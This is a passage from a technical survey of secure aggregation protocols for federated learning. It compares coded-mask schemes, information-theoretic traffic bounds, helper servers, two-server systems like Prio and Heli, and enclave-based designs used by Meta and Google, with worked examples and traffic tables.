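LightSecAgg's speed advantage grew with bandwidth. For the small convolutional network, it was 8.5 times faster than SecAgg at 98 Mb/s, a typical 4G speed, and 13.5 times faster at 802 Mb/s, a typical 5G speed. Over the same range, its speedup over SecAgg+ rose from 2.9 to 4.4 times. Even 98 Mb/s is about twelve times the 1 MB per second that McMahan's group had in mind for uploads. At that slower speed, a client would need about 24 seconds to send its coded pieces for this model, much less than the server time saved in the experiment.

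### Updates that arrive at different times

In asynchronous training, the server collects updates in a buffer as they arrive and changes the model whenever the buffer is full, instead of waiting for every phone to finish the same round. Slow phones don't delay the others, but some updates are based on older versions of the model.

Pairwise masks fail when a buffer mixes updates from different rounds. If Alice started from the round 5 model and Bob from the round 7 model, they used different seeds, so their masks don't cancel. They cannot agree on a common seed in advance because nobody knows which updates will end up in the same buffer.

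In LightSecAgg, each mask belongs to a single client and doesn't have to cancel against another client's mask. Clients label their coded pieces with the round in which they downloaded the model. When the buffer is full, the server tells the clients which updates the buffer contains, and they add up the matching pieces. Decoding works even though the masks come from different rounds.

The server usually gives older updates less weight. An update τ rounds late might get the weight 1/(1 + τ), but masked arithmetic works only with whole numbers. To get whole numbers, So and colleagues multiply the weights by 64 and round them, so a fresh update counts 64 times and one that is a round late counts 32 times. The server applies these weights to the uploads and the clients apply them to the coded pieces, so the sum of the weighted masks is still correct. Weights of up to 64 add six bits to the largest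 possible sum, and every masked number must have room for them.

So and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, a buffer of ten updates and delays of up to ten rounds. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost the same as with FedBuff, an asynchronous method that can protect its buffer with an enclave. They measured only accuracy, not how much traffic or time the extra coded pieces add. With a buffer of ten, each update is hidden among only ten clients.

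### SwiftAgg+: clients that add before the server does

In LightSecAgg, the server still receives a full-length upload from every client. *SwiftAgg+* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and colleagues, 2022) removed these uploads by assuming that clients can send messages directly to one another. As in FastSecAgg, clients share their updates instead of masks, but SwiftAgg+ uses an MDS code with shorter pieces.

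One of the paper's examples has twelve clients, of whom two may collude and one may drop out. Each client cuts its update into nine parts, adds two random parts, and uses all eleven as the coefficients of a polynomial. It sends every other client one value of the polynomial, which is a ninth as long as the update. Each client adds up the values it receives and sends the total to the server, which can decode the sum of the updates from any eleven totals. Each client sends 12/9 of an update in all, and the server receives 11/9 of an update from all clients combined.

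In general, a client sends at most N/(N − T − D) masked updates, and the server needs

$$1+\frac{T}{N-T-D}$$

in total. For the example round with 512 colluders and 308 dropouts, a client sends about five masked updates, one fewer than in LightSecAgg. The server needs only 3.5, or 12 MB, whereas SecAgg's server receives about 3.5 GB.

That saving requires direct connections between clients. Phones generally don't have them, and a server relaying the coded pieces would handle 17.5 GB in each direction. Clients can reduce the number of connections by forming groups that pass totals up a tree. In the twelve-client example, two groups of six need 42 links instead of 78, but each client then sends two full updates' worth of data. If a client in the lower group drops out, the client above it can't contribute either, because it never receives the total it was supposed to pass on.

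The analysis assumes that a client that drops out sends nothing to anyone. If a client lost its connection after sending half of its pieces, some totals would include its update and others would not, and the server could not decode them together. The clients would first have to agree on whose pieces to count, which would take another round of messages.

Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues prove that the server's traffic approaches the theoretical minimum of one update as N grows, if the number of colluders grows more slowly than N. They argue that hacking 50 of 100 users is harder than hacking one of two. This is plausible for an outside attacker, but a malicious server can create as many fake clients as it likes.

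Lower thresholds make the comparison kinder to coded protocols. The next table assumes that 102 of the 1,024 clients collude and 97 drop out, roughly the limits of FastSecAgg's example settings. Turbo-Aggregate uses groups of ten, so its privacy guarantee is much weaker than the others':

| Protocol | Client sends | Client receives |
|---|---|---|
| SecAgg | 3.5 MB | 0.13 MB |
| SwiftAgg+ | 4.2 MB | 4.2 MB |
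| LightSecAgg | 7.6 MB | 4.2 MB |
| FastSecAgg | 17.1 MB | 17.1 MB |
| Turbo-Aggregate | 136 MB | 136 MB |

Even under these conditions, a client in SwiftAgg+ sends about a fifth more than in SecAgg and receives over thirty times as much.

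## 2021 to 2026: a trusted key dealer and the least traffic possible

The coded protocols save server time but need long setup messages. Information theorists studying the least traffic that secure aggregation requires first left out the setup traffic. They assumed a trusted key dealer, who gives the clients related random keys before the round and then takes no part, and worked out the least that clients must send afterwards. Later work removed the dealer, and two papers from 2026 also count the traffic that creates the keys. All these results assume honest-but-curious parties and require information-theoretic security, so the keys must be truly random.

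### Why every client sends two messages

One upload per client is not enough to handle dropouts safely, so Zhao and Sun let clients send a second message after the server announces which clients remain.

Zhu, Wan and Caire (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* that any protocol able to handle dropouts needs the second message even when nobody drops out. If the uploads alone revealed the total of all clients, the server could count a slow client as dropped, obtain the sum of the others, and, once the late upload arrived, subtract that sum from the total to learn the slow client's update.

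Zhao and Sun's theorem gives the minimum length of both messages. If U is at most T, no protocol works. Otherwise, for every symbol of the sum, each client must send at least

$$R_1 \ge 1 \ \text{ symbol in the first message and }\ R_2 \ge \frac{1}{U-T}\ \text{ symbols in the second.}$$

One scheme reaches both minimums at once. The number of clients does not appear in the formula, only the distance between the two thresholds.

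In the example round with 512 colluders and U = 922, the first message is 3.4 MB long and the second 8.3 kB. LightSecAgg sends exactly these amounts after its setup, so no protocol with the same guarantee can send less in that phase. With U = 513, the second message has to be as long as the first. SecAgg needs only 33 kB of shares at the same threshold, which is possible only because its security is computational.

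### The scheme for three clients

Suppose at least two of three clients finish and one may collude with the server, so U = 2 and T = 1. The updates are again 2, 5 and 1, and all arithmetic is modulo 11. The dealer gives Alice the mask 6, Bob 4 and Carol 9. It then goes through every possible list of survivors, adds up the masks on that list and splits the total into Shamir shares. Zhao and Sun use a matrix for this step, but with these thresholds a straight line does the same job. With the slopes 3, 5, 7 and 2, the shares are:

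| Survivors | Sum of masks | Alice's share | Bob's share | Carol's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob | 10 | 2 | 5 | – |
| Alice, Carol | 4 | 9 | – | 8 |
| Bob, Carol | 2 | – | 5 | 1 |
| All three | 8 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The clients upload 8, 9 and 10. If Alice drops out, the server announces Bob and Carol, who send their shares for that list, 5 and 1. The server computes 3·5 − 2·1 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and subtracts 2 from 9 + 10. The result is 17, which is 6 modulo 11, the sum of Bob's and Carol's updates. If Alice's upload arrives after all, her mask still protects it. Even if Bob colludes with the server, he has only one share for each list that includes Alice, and one share reveals nothing about the sum of the masks.

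If nobody colludes, the second message can be half as long, because the dealer needs no random slopes and can pack two numbers of the summed mask into each pair of shares.

### Why no scheme can send less

The bound on the first message holds because a client can drop out after finishing its upload. The sum must still include that client's update, which nobody else knows, so the upload must carry the whole update.

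For the second message, Zhao and Sun compare two lists of survivors. Suppose U + 1 clients upload and the server announces all of them. The server may then learn the sum of those U + 1 updates and no other sum. But the T colluders can also work out which messages they would have sent if the last client had dropped out and the list had contained only U names. Those T messages and the uploads together must reveal nothing about the sum of the U updates, or the server would learn something it should not.

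Now suppose only U clients really do survive. The server needs their second messages to find the sum, but T of these messages contribute nothing, so the other U − T must supply everything. If the sum has d numbers and each second message has length ℓ, then

$$d \le (U-T)\,\ell.$$

Both bounds treat every possible update as equally likely. Clients that know more about the possible values can sometimes send less. In one of Zhao and Sun's examples, one client holds 5, 8 or 10, another holds 0, 2 or 5, and the server wants the sum modulo 11. Only seven different sums can occur, and the clients can do all the masking modulo 7 by relabelling their numbers. In 2021 Zhao and Sun knew of no general formula for such savings, even with two clients.

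### What the dealer has to deliver

The dealer leaves before anyone drops out, so it has to prepare for every possible list of survivors. Each client stores its own mask and one share for every list that includes it. With 10 clients and U = 6, a client stores 256 shares. With 20 clients and U = 11, it stores 262,144. In the example round with U = 922, each client would store more than 10^142 shares.

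A dealer could avoid this growth by handing out coded pieces of each client's mask, as the clients in LightSecAgg do. In the example round with U = 922, each client would download 3.4 MB for its own mask and 8.5 MB of pieces, or 11.9 MB in all.

Zhao and Sun's theorem does not count the traffic needed to deliver the keys. Li, Zhang and Caire defend this convention in a footnote to *Optimal Key Rates for Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion* (2025). They acknowledge that delivery takes communication, but argue that it happens only once and does not affect the capacity they calculate. This is reasonable for a single sum, but a mask is safe to use only once, so 1,500 rounds of federated training would require 1,500 deliveries, or about 18 GB of keys per client.

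The dealer also knows every mask. If it colludes with the server, the server can subtract each mask from the matching upload and read all 1,024 updates without any client's help. The collusion threshold doesn't prevent this, because it limits only how many clients may collude. Keeping the dealer offline during the round doesn't help much either, because if the dealer keeps copies of the masks, or someone steals them, the server can still unmask any uploads it has stored.

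### Keys that clients make themselves

Zhu and colleagues describe a line of work by Wan and colleagues that replaced the dealer with groupwise keys. Every group of G clients shares one random key, and all the keys have the same length. The pairwise masks of SecAgg are the case G = 2. As Yi and colleagues note, any member of a group can generate the group's key and send it to the others. A colluder exposes the keys of all its groups, so a group can have at most N − T members. If groups were larger, every group would include at least one of the T colluders, and all the keys would be exposed.

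Wan and colleagues determined the minimum length of the upload and of the second message for this arrangement, but they took the shared keys as given. In June 2026 Yi and colleagues counted the traffic that creates the keys. They allowed clients to exchange keys in any way they like and assumed that nobody drops out. Measured in masked updates and added up over all clients, the minimum traffic is

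$$\text{setup: } \frac{N(N-1)}{N-T}, \qquad \text{upload: } N.$$

With 1,024 clients, of whom 512 might collude, even the best possible design needs about twice as much traffic for setup as for the upload. Setup takes the equivalent of 2,046 masked updates, and the upload takes 1,024. Each client sends about 6.8 MB of keys, receives as much, and then uploads 3.4 MB. If only 51 clients might collude, setup and the upload would need nearly equal traffic.

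The proof depends on the links between honest clients, because colluders know every key they send or receive. Whichever T clients collude, the other N − T have to hide everything about their updates except the total. This takes at least N − T − 1 updates' worth of random numbers that the colluders have never seen, all sent between honest clients. In the example round, the 512 honest clients need 511 masked updates' worth of such keys, but only about a quarter of all links join two honest clients. The clients don't know which links these are, so they have to send about four times that amount in total.

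Yi and colleagues also constructed a scheme that reaches the minimum. Its keys are much shorter than the update, and clients stretch them to the update's length. Suppose there are three clients, one of whom may collude, and each update is two numbers modulo 11. Every client sends each of the others a one-number key. Alice, Bob and Carol have the public multipliers 1, 2 and 3. If Bob sends Alice the key 4, both use Bob's multiplier to stretch it into the pair (4, 8). Alice adds this pair to her update and Bob subtracts it from his. If Alice sends Bob the key 3, it becomes (3, 3), which Bob adds and Alice subtracts. All the pairs cancel when the updates are summed.

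One stretched key would be a poor mask because its second number can be computed from its first. But even if Carol colludes with the server, Alice still has two keys that Carol doesn't know, one in each direction between her and Bob. These keys have different multipliers, so together they form a mask that is equally likely to be any of the 121 possible pairs. With N clients and T colluders, each honest client still has secret keys with N − T different multipliers, including its own, so keys of one number each can protect N − T numbers.

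Zhao and Sun had earlier achieved the same key length with random matrices, but only for impractically long updates. Yi and colleagues put that scheme's minimum update length at 360 numbers for five clients with two colluders, compared with three in their own. Zhao and Sun's minimum grows with the factorial of the number of clients.

### Adding dropouts

The scheme of Yi and colleagues fails if even one client disappears, because that client's masks no longer cancel. In October 2026 Zhu and colleagues published bounds for rounds with dropouts. They let D clients miss the upload and S clients miss the later phase in which the server removes the masks. A client that missed the upload may come back and help with the removal. Their scheme must cope with every pattern in which privacy is possible at all, which means any D below N and any S up to N − T − 1. In masked updates added up over all clients,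 its traffic is

$$\text{setup: } N(N-1), \qquad \text{upload: } N-D, \qquad \text{mask removal: } \frac{N-S}{N-S-T}.$$

The last term depends on how many clients actually drop out, whereas earlier schemes fix the length of the second message in advance for the worst case they are designed to tolerate.

The paper illustrates the method with five clients, two possible colluders and masks of six numbers. Each client encodes its mask in three layers. The first layer splits the six numbers between two polynomials, each containing three mask numbers and two random ones, so it takes five values to determine each polynomial. If all five clients answer, each sends one value per polynomial and the server can remove the masks.

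If only four answer, the server is one value short for both polynomials. The second layer repeats one mask number from each of them in a new polynomial that four values determine. Every client then sends one more value. The server recovers the two repeated numbers, and the four values it already has are enough for the rest. The third layer does the same when only three clients answer:

| Clients that answer | Numbers each sends | Numbers the server receives |
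|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |

A scheme designed in advance for three answers would always need 18 numbers. The difference is much larger in the example round. If all 1,024 clients answer, each sends 6.7 kB and the server receives 6.8 MB. If 102 are missing, each remaining client sends 8.3 kB. Each has to send the full 3.4 MB only in the worst case, when 511 are missing. A scheme with its threshold fixed at 513 would require 3.4 MB answers every time, for a total of about 1.75 GB.

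The drawback is the setup, in which each client sends every other client coded pieces that together are as long as a masked update. In the example round, each client sends 3.5 GB and receives 3.5 GB, as much as in the original pairwise scheme without seeds.

### A gap of two, and one open case

Zhu and colleagues prove that the upload is as short as possible. For setup, their lower bound is

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{N-T}{N-T-1}.$$

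This is slightly more than one masked update for each pair of clients. The scheme sends two per pair, one in each direction, so it uses less than twice the minimum. In the example round, each client would have to send at least 1.75 GB on average, and under this scheme it sends 3.5 GB. Nobody knows where between these figures the true minimum lies. The two figures are equal only if all but two of the clients may collude.

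A second inequality in the paper shows that if N is greater than 2T + 1, a scheme that uses the least possible randomness must send at least N(N − 1) masked updates during setup. Reducing this traffic would therefore require clients to generate more random numbers. With five clients and two colluders, the paper's scheme needs 15 updates' worth of random numbers in total, compared with 30 for a groupwise scheme and 37 for Zhao and Sun's.

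The traffic for removing the masks is also the least possible, except in one case where the minimum is still unknown. In that case, no more than T clients upload an update, but every client answers during mask removal. The usual argument shows that the messages of T colluders are useless to the server. It fails here because the colluders might include everyone who uploaded, leaving no honest update to hide. The case matters little in practice, because in the example round at least half of the clients would have to miss the upload and then all come back.

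### The cost of preparing for every pattern

The 3.5 GB of setup traffic comes mainly from the requirement to survive up to 511 dropouts. Zhu and colleagues apply the same requirement to LightSecAgg in their comparison and get the same figure, N(N − 1). But LightSecAgg can fix a higher threshold in advance. With U = 922, each client sends 8.5 MB of setup messages, about 1/400 as much, though the round fails if more than 102 clients drop out.

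For phones, that is usually the better choice. Google found average dropout rates between 6% and 10%, and a LightSecAgg round that can lose 204 clients, or 20%, needs only 11.3 MB of setup per client. If U equals N, LightSecAgg's total setup of N(N − 1)/(U − T) masked updates matches Yi and colleagues' minimum for rounds without dropouts, although LightSecAgg would still need its second message. Neither 2026 theorem gives the minimum setup for a fixed threshold in between.

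The next table compares the traffic in the example round with 512 possible colluders. The expansion factors count both directions:

| Protocol | Dropouts tolerated | Setup sent per client | Second message | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | 0 | 6.8 MB | None | 8.1 |
| LightSecAgg, U = 922 | 102 | 8.5 MB | 8.3 kB | 9.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 511 | 3.5 GB | 6.7 kB to 3.4 MB | About 3,330 |
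| SecAgg, U = 513 | 511 | 65 kB | 33 kB | 1.73 |

### How seeds get around the bounds

SecAgg's setup is about a hundred times smaller than the minimum Yi and colleagues proved, and SecAgg also tolerates dropouts. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because the theorem counts truly random keys, whereas SecAgg's clients share only short seeds.

The scheme of Yi and colleagues also works with seeds. Each pair of clients can run a Diffie–Hellman exchange and expand the result into their two short keys. In the example round, a client then downloads 33 kB of public keys instead of 6.8 MB of random numbers. Because the keys are so short, it generates only about four updates' worth of pseudorandom numbers, compared with 1,023 updates' worth in SecAgg. But it still has to combine the keys of all 1,023 partners at every position of its update, so total computation may not fall by nearly as much.

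Seeds do not shorten the coded pieces of LightSecAgg or of Zhu and colleagues in the same way, because each piece mixes a mask with random numbers that its recipient must not know.

Phones would gain little from the longer keys. The 2026 theorems assume private channels between clients, but phones send their messages through the server and have to encrypt them. If they use keys from a Diffie–Hellman exchange, an adversary that can break the exchange can also read the random numbers in the messages. The protection is then computational again, despite the megabytes of true randomness. Yi and colleagues mention quantum key distribution as an alternative, which might suit a few institutions with dedicated links.

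### Networks with relays or no server

Researchers have extended Zhao and Sun's result to other networks, again with a dealer whose traffic they leave out. In *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) place relays between the clients and the server. Each relay adds up its clients' uploads and must learn nothing about them. At least U₀ relays survive, each with at least V₀ surviving clients, and aggregation is possible only if U₀V₀ is greater than T. Clients and relays then send at least one symbol per symbol of the sum in the first round. In the second round, a client sends at least

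$$\frac{V_0}{U_0V_0-T}.$$

Suppose the example round has 32 relays with 32 clients each, and at least 29 relays survive with at least 29 clients each. The server receives 32 uploads instead of 1,024, or 109 MB instead of 3.5 GB. But each client's second message is 300 kB, compared with 10 kB if the same 841 survivors sent theirs directly to the server. The exact minimum for the relays' second message is still unknown in general, but in this example it lies between 284 kB and 300 kB.

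Without a server, every client broadcasts its messages and computes the sum itself. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second message must be at least 1/(U − T − 1) as long as the update, and that aggregation is impossible if U is at most T + 1. The extra 1 appears because a curious client that receives the messages also has a key, so it counts as one more colluder. This barely changes what each client sends, but in the example round every client would have to receive the uploads of all the others, about 3.5 GB.

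Li and colleagues (2025) studied how many random numbers the dealer needs in a serverless network without dropouts when only some clients require protection. Protecting all N clients takes as many random numbers as there are values in N − 1 updates. In an example with five clients, two of whom need protection against certain groups of colluders, three updates' worth is enough instead of four. Each client's message stays the same length.

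## 2017 to 2026: second servers and secure hardware as trusted parties

A key dealer leaves before the round starts, so it has to prepare for every possible dropout. A trusted party that stays online can wait to see which clients finish, then help the server remove exactly their masks. Each client only has to send this party a short seed, which eliminates nearly all the setup traffic. The trusted party can be a second organisation or an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment inside the server operator's own data centre. In both cases, privacy depends on keeping the trusted party's secrets from the server rather than on how many clients collude.

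### A helper that adds up masks

The simplest design has four steps:

1. Each client picks a random 16-byte seed, expands it into a mask and adds the mask to its update.
2. The client sends the server its masked update, along with the seed, encrypted so that only the helper can read it.
3. The server adds up the masked updates and forwards the encrypted seeds to the helper.
4. The helper expands each seed, adds up the masks and sends the total to the server, which subtracts it.

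*Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes this protocol as part of Meta's federated learning system, where an enclave acts as the helper. A separate organisation could be the helper instead.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol hold the updates 2, 5 and 1 and pick the masks 6, 4 and 9, with all arithmetic modulo 10. They send the server their masked updates, 8, 9 and 0, which add up to 7. The helper returns 9, the sum of the masks. The server computes 7 − 9 = 8, which is the sum of the original updates.

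In the example round, each client uploads a masked update of 3.4 MB and roughly a hundred bytes for the encrypted seed and key agreement. The expansion factor is 1.625, due entirely to the wider numbers. The server receives 3.5 GB of masked updates, as in SecAgg. The helper receives 16 kB of seeds, plus encryption overhead, and sends back one 3.4 MB vector. If 102 clients drop out, the helper generates 922 masks, while a SecAgg server would generate about 95,000.

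Seeds work here because the helper expands each one separately, whereas the server in LightSecAgg recovers only a sum. The helper can also remove the masks of any set of survivors, so U no longer has to exceed T. Any number of clients may drop out, as long as the helper's required minimum remain.

### Why the helper may answer only once

Suppose the server first asks for the sum of all three masks and gets 9. It then claims that Carol dropped out, asks for the sum of Alice's and Bob's masks, and gets 0. The difference, 9, is Carol's mask. The server subtracts it from her upload of 0 and gets 1 modulo 10, which is her update. In general, if m_j is client j's mask and S is a set of survivors that includes client i,

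$$\sum_{j\in S}m_j-\sum_{j\in S\setminus\{i\}}m_j=m_i.$$

To prevent this, the helper in Papaya keeps one running total and releases it once, only after a minimum number of clients have contributed. It then ignores all further messages from the server. Each client encrypts its seed for one particular instance of the helper, so the server cannot start a second copy and get a different total from it.

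A server can still get around the minimum by creating fake clients. If the helper requires 1,000 contributions, the server can combine Carol's upload with 999 fake ones, then subtract the fake values to recover hers. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) treats such Sybil attacks as a major weakness of cryptographic secure aggregation in general. A helper can make these attacks harder by accepting only registered devices.

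If the helper gives the server the seeds, the server can read every update in the round without any client's help. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) argues that clients have no more reason to trust a third party than to trust the server. The third party might itself want the data, or someone could bribe, hack or impersonate it. A government with power over both organisations could also order them to combine their records.

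A helper can protect past rounds by deleting the seeds and the private keys that decrypt them after each round. It must delete the keys as well because the server may have kept encrypted copies of the seeds.

### Two servers and the cost of checking inputs

A masked update and its mask are additive shares of the update, like those that Beguier and colleagues used between hospitals. Using a seed helper is therefore a form of two-server aggregation, which is also how Prio, a 2017 system, collects statistics from users' devices.

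If a client in the example round sent a full-length share to each of two servers, it would upload 6.8 MB, for an expansion factor of 3.25. But one of the two shares is a random vector, so the client can send a seed in its place, which brings the factor back to 1.625.

Prio also protects the sum from dishonest clients. Because neither server can see a client's value, a client could answer a yes-or-no question with a million and spoil the total. Each client therefore attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its value is allowed without revealing it. For a yes-or-no value m, the client need only prove that m(m − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. The two servers check the proof together by exchanging short messages.

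These proofs need much larger numbers than a plain sum does, about 16 bytes each in the version that Lehmkuhl, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues tested in *Heli*. At that size, an update with 2^20 values would take at least 16.8 MB, eight times its raw size. Checking inputs is therefore practical for short statistics but requires a lot of communication for model updates.

The second server also needs an operator that users trust not to share data with the first. According to Lehmkuhl and colleagues, only Divvi Up now offers this service to other organisations. It charges a fee and requires a business negotiation, both of which they see as serious barriers to casual use. In Prio, the second server's work grows with the number of clients, so an organisation serving thousands of apps would need enough capacity for all their users.

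### Heli: one heavy server and one light one

Heli moves almost all of this work to a heavy server run by the app's developer, so that a nonprofit with a small budget could run the other, light server. The light server gives each client a secret key once, when the client joins. After that, clients communicate only with the heavy server.

In round r, all parties use a hash function to turn the round's name into a number h. If client i has the key k_i and the value m_i, it sends

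$$c_i=h^{k_i}g^{m_i},$$

where g is a public number. When the heavy server multiplies these messages, the exponents add up:

$$\prod_i c_i=h^{\sum_i k_i}\,g^{\sum_i m_i}.$$

The light server knows the sum of the keys, so it can divide out the first factor and find the exponent of the second.

Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 23, with g = 2 and h = 3. Alice, Bob and Carol have the keys 4, 2 and 3 and the values 2, 5 and 1. They send 2, 12 and 8, and the heavy server multiplies these to get 8. The keys add up to 9, so the light server divides by 3^9, which is 18 modulo 23, and gets 3. This is 2^8 modulo 23, so the sum is 8.

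The heavy server cannot obtain Alice's value by submitting only her message, because the light server would divide by the masks of all three clients. With realistically large numbers, the result would almost certainly not be a power of g with a small exponent, so decryption would fail. If some clients are offline, the heavy server must list them, and the light server leaves out their keys. The light server answers only once per round, for the same reason as the seed helper. Because h changes every round, clients can keep their keys indefinitely.

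Lehmkuhl and colleagues compared Heli with Prio and with Whisper, another two-server system. They ran all three on Amazon's cloud, with ten million clients who each held 32 yes-or-no values and 10% of clients offline:

| System | Upload per client | Cost of first server | Cost of second server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | 1.05 kB | 15.5 cents | 15.5 cents |
| Whisper | 2.34 kB | 3 cents | 3 cents |
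| Heli | 6.64 kB | 113 cents | 0.000025 cents |

Heli's light server finished in 6.5 milliseconds. Its one-time setup for ten million clients would cost an estimated 32 cents, about the same as running a Prio server for two rounds. Heli costs more overall, but the developer bears nearly all of the cost.

Reducing the computation removes only part of the obstacle that Divvi Up illustrates. The two operators must still agree on which clients are genuine, which values are allowed and how many clients may be missing. The limit on missing clients affects privacy, because a dishonest heavy server can falsely report up to that number of clients as offline.

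Heli would be a poor choice for training models. Each value becomes a 32-byte message, so the messages alone would total 34 MB in the example round, and proofs add much more. In the published measurements, each extra yes-or-no value adds about 190 bytes to the upload, or roughly 200 MB for 2^20 values.

### Enclaves: checking the code instead of the operator

An enclave lets the organisation that runs the server provide the trusted party too. The processor keeps the enclave's memory hidden from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It also signs a statement about the code running inside, called an attestation, which clients can check before they send anything. In Papaya, which uses Intel's SGX enclaves, this works as follows:

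1. Meta publishes the enclave's source code and a hash, or short fingerprint, of the compiled program.
2. The processor signs the hash of the program it is running, the hash of its settings and a key-exchange message from the enclave.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones. If they match, it encrypts its seed with a key that only this enclave can compute.

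The settings matter as much as the code, because they include the minimum number of clients. Meta can update the program by adding the new version to a public, append-only log. Clients accept only programs in the log, and outsiders can inspect every version.

Clients that trust an enclave don't need masks, because they can encrypt their updates and let the enclave decrypt and add them. This removes the overhead of the wider numbers, since each client sends ordinary 16-bit values and only the enclave needs the extra bits to hold the sum. In the example round, each client uploads 2.1 MB, for an expansion factor of almost exactly 1. Clients can also compress their updates in any way they like. For example, a client could send the largest 1% of its entries, each with a 20-bit position, in 47 kB.

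| Arrangement in the example round | Client sends and receives | Expansion factor | What would expose updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAgg | 3.6 MB | 1.73 | More than 512 colluding clients |
| Seed helper | 3.4 MB | 1.63 | Helper colluding with the server |
| Two servers with Prio's proofs | At least 16.8 MB | At least 8 | Collusion between the servers |
| Heli | About 200 MB | About 95 | Collusion between the servers |
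| Enclave that decrypts updates | 2.1 MB | 1.00 | A flaw in the hardware or its attestation |

Meta still chose seeds because moving data into an SGX enclave is slow. Huba and colleagues measured the transfer of a single 20 MB update and calculated that 1,000 of them would take about 6.5 seconds. With seeds, the same 1,000 clients send the enclave only 16 kB in total. This comparison leaves out the time the enclave needs to regenerate 1,000 masks, though it can do this as clients report in. At the same transfer speed, all the unmasked updates in the example round would take only about 0.7 seconds to transfer, so using seeds there would save little time and would add 1.3 MB to each phone's upload.

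### Papaya: fewer uploads for the same model

Papaya makes a bigger saving by dropping fixed rounds. It uses FedBuff, the asynchronous method that So and colleagues compared with LightSecAgg, and changes the model each time K updates have arrived. An update that started from a model that is s versions old gets the weight 1/√(1 + s). Pairwise masks fail in asynchronous training, but a seed helper works because clients don't have to know about one another.

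Fixed rounds waste a lot of time waiting for slow phones. When the server waited for all 1,000 clients, an average round took 21 times as long as an average client's training. Servers can avoid the wait by inviting 30% more clients than they need and discarding the slowest. But the slowest phones often hold the most training data, so the model then learns less from their users.

Huba and colleagues trained a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. The table shows the results after one million client updates. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better:

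| Training method | Time | Perplexity, all clients | Perplexity, clients with the most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rounds, wait for everyone | 130.6 hours | 68.4 | 47.8 |
| Fixed rounds, discard the slowest | 18.6 hours | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| FedBuff | 18.3 hours | 57.3 | 38.5 |

FedBuff produced a better model from the same number of updates. With many phones training at once, it reached a target accuracy five times faster than fixed rounds that discarded the slowest phones, and needed about an eighth as many uploads. Removing SecAgg's 11% overhead for keys and shares would save far less. Part of the gain comes from changing the model more often, after K = 100 updates instead of about 1,000, so each sum hides a client among fewer others. Papaya did not yet add noise for differential privacy.

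Clients can achieve this saving without an enclave by using masks that work across training rounds, as in LightSecAgg. *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2021) takes this approach and argues that doing without enclaves allows buffers of any size. Papaya instead addresses the enclave's limit on buffer size by using seeds to keep the data that enters the enclave small.

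Meta later also used enclaves for statistics. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on a population of nearly 100 million Android devices. The enclave runs deliberately simple code that adds up reports, drops groups with too few people and can add noise. Each phone checks a query's privacy settings before answering. Analysts can get results within a day.

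### Google's ledger: limits on how often data can be used

Google's design, confidential federated computations, lets phones upload encrypted data that the server processes later. Phones no longer have to upload at the same time, but the operator now stores data that it could try to analyse more than once. For example, it could compute a sum with and without Carol's data, or repeat a noisy calculation until the noise averages out.

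To prevent this, Eichner and colleagues put the decryption keys in an enclave they call the ledger. Each phone attaches a policy to its upload that specifies which programs may process it, how many times, and how much noise they must add. The ledger gives keys only to enclaves that run those programs, and records each use. Since it handles only keys, its workload doesn't grow with the size of the uploads.

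An operator who restarted the ledger to erase its usage records would also erase the keys, making the data unreadable. A crash would have the same effect, so Google runs several synchronized copies of the ledger in separate enclaves. The published policies, programs and ledger code let outsiders check what the server may do with the data.

The enclave can also add all the noise needed for differential privacy, which protects better against fake clients than having each client add a small share. If 1,023 of 1,024 clients are fake, only the real client's own share of the noise protects it. An enclave adds the full amount whoever the other clients are, and the noise doesn't make any client's upload larger.

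*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, March 2025) reported that Google was using the system to find words missing from Gboard's dictionaries. It found 3,600 Indonesian words in two days, while the earlier method took weeks. In the earlier method, each phone added its own noise, which gave a weak guarantee of ε = 10 per day against a server that looked at individual reports. The new guarantee is ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per week, if the enclaves work as intended.

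By October 2025, Google was also running a language model inside an enclave to sort transcripts from Pixel phones' Recorder app by topic (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). The transcripts come from users who have agreed to help improve the app, and only noisy totals for each topic leave the enclave.

### Uploading training data instead of updates

These systems let phones upload at different times, but Daly and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that phones still had to be online during training to compute updates. Phones that were rarely available therefore had less influence on the model.

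Google has since moved the training itself into enclaves. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system now in production for Gboard. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, and enclaves then run every training round. Phones don't have to download the model for training, and the upload size depends on how much data a phone holds, not on the number of model parameters.

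One upload can also serve several rounds. For an English model, Google collected 11.8 million uploads and planned 5,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions each. That is 32.5 million contributions, or nearly three per upload on average. The old system would have required a model download and a new update for each one.

The new system also reaches more people. When Google trained a Japanese model with the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million received no work and 6.5 million received some but didn't finish it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

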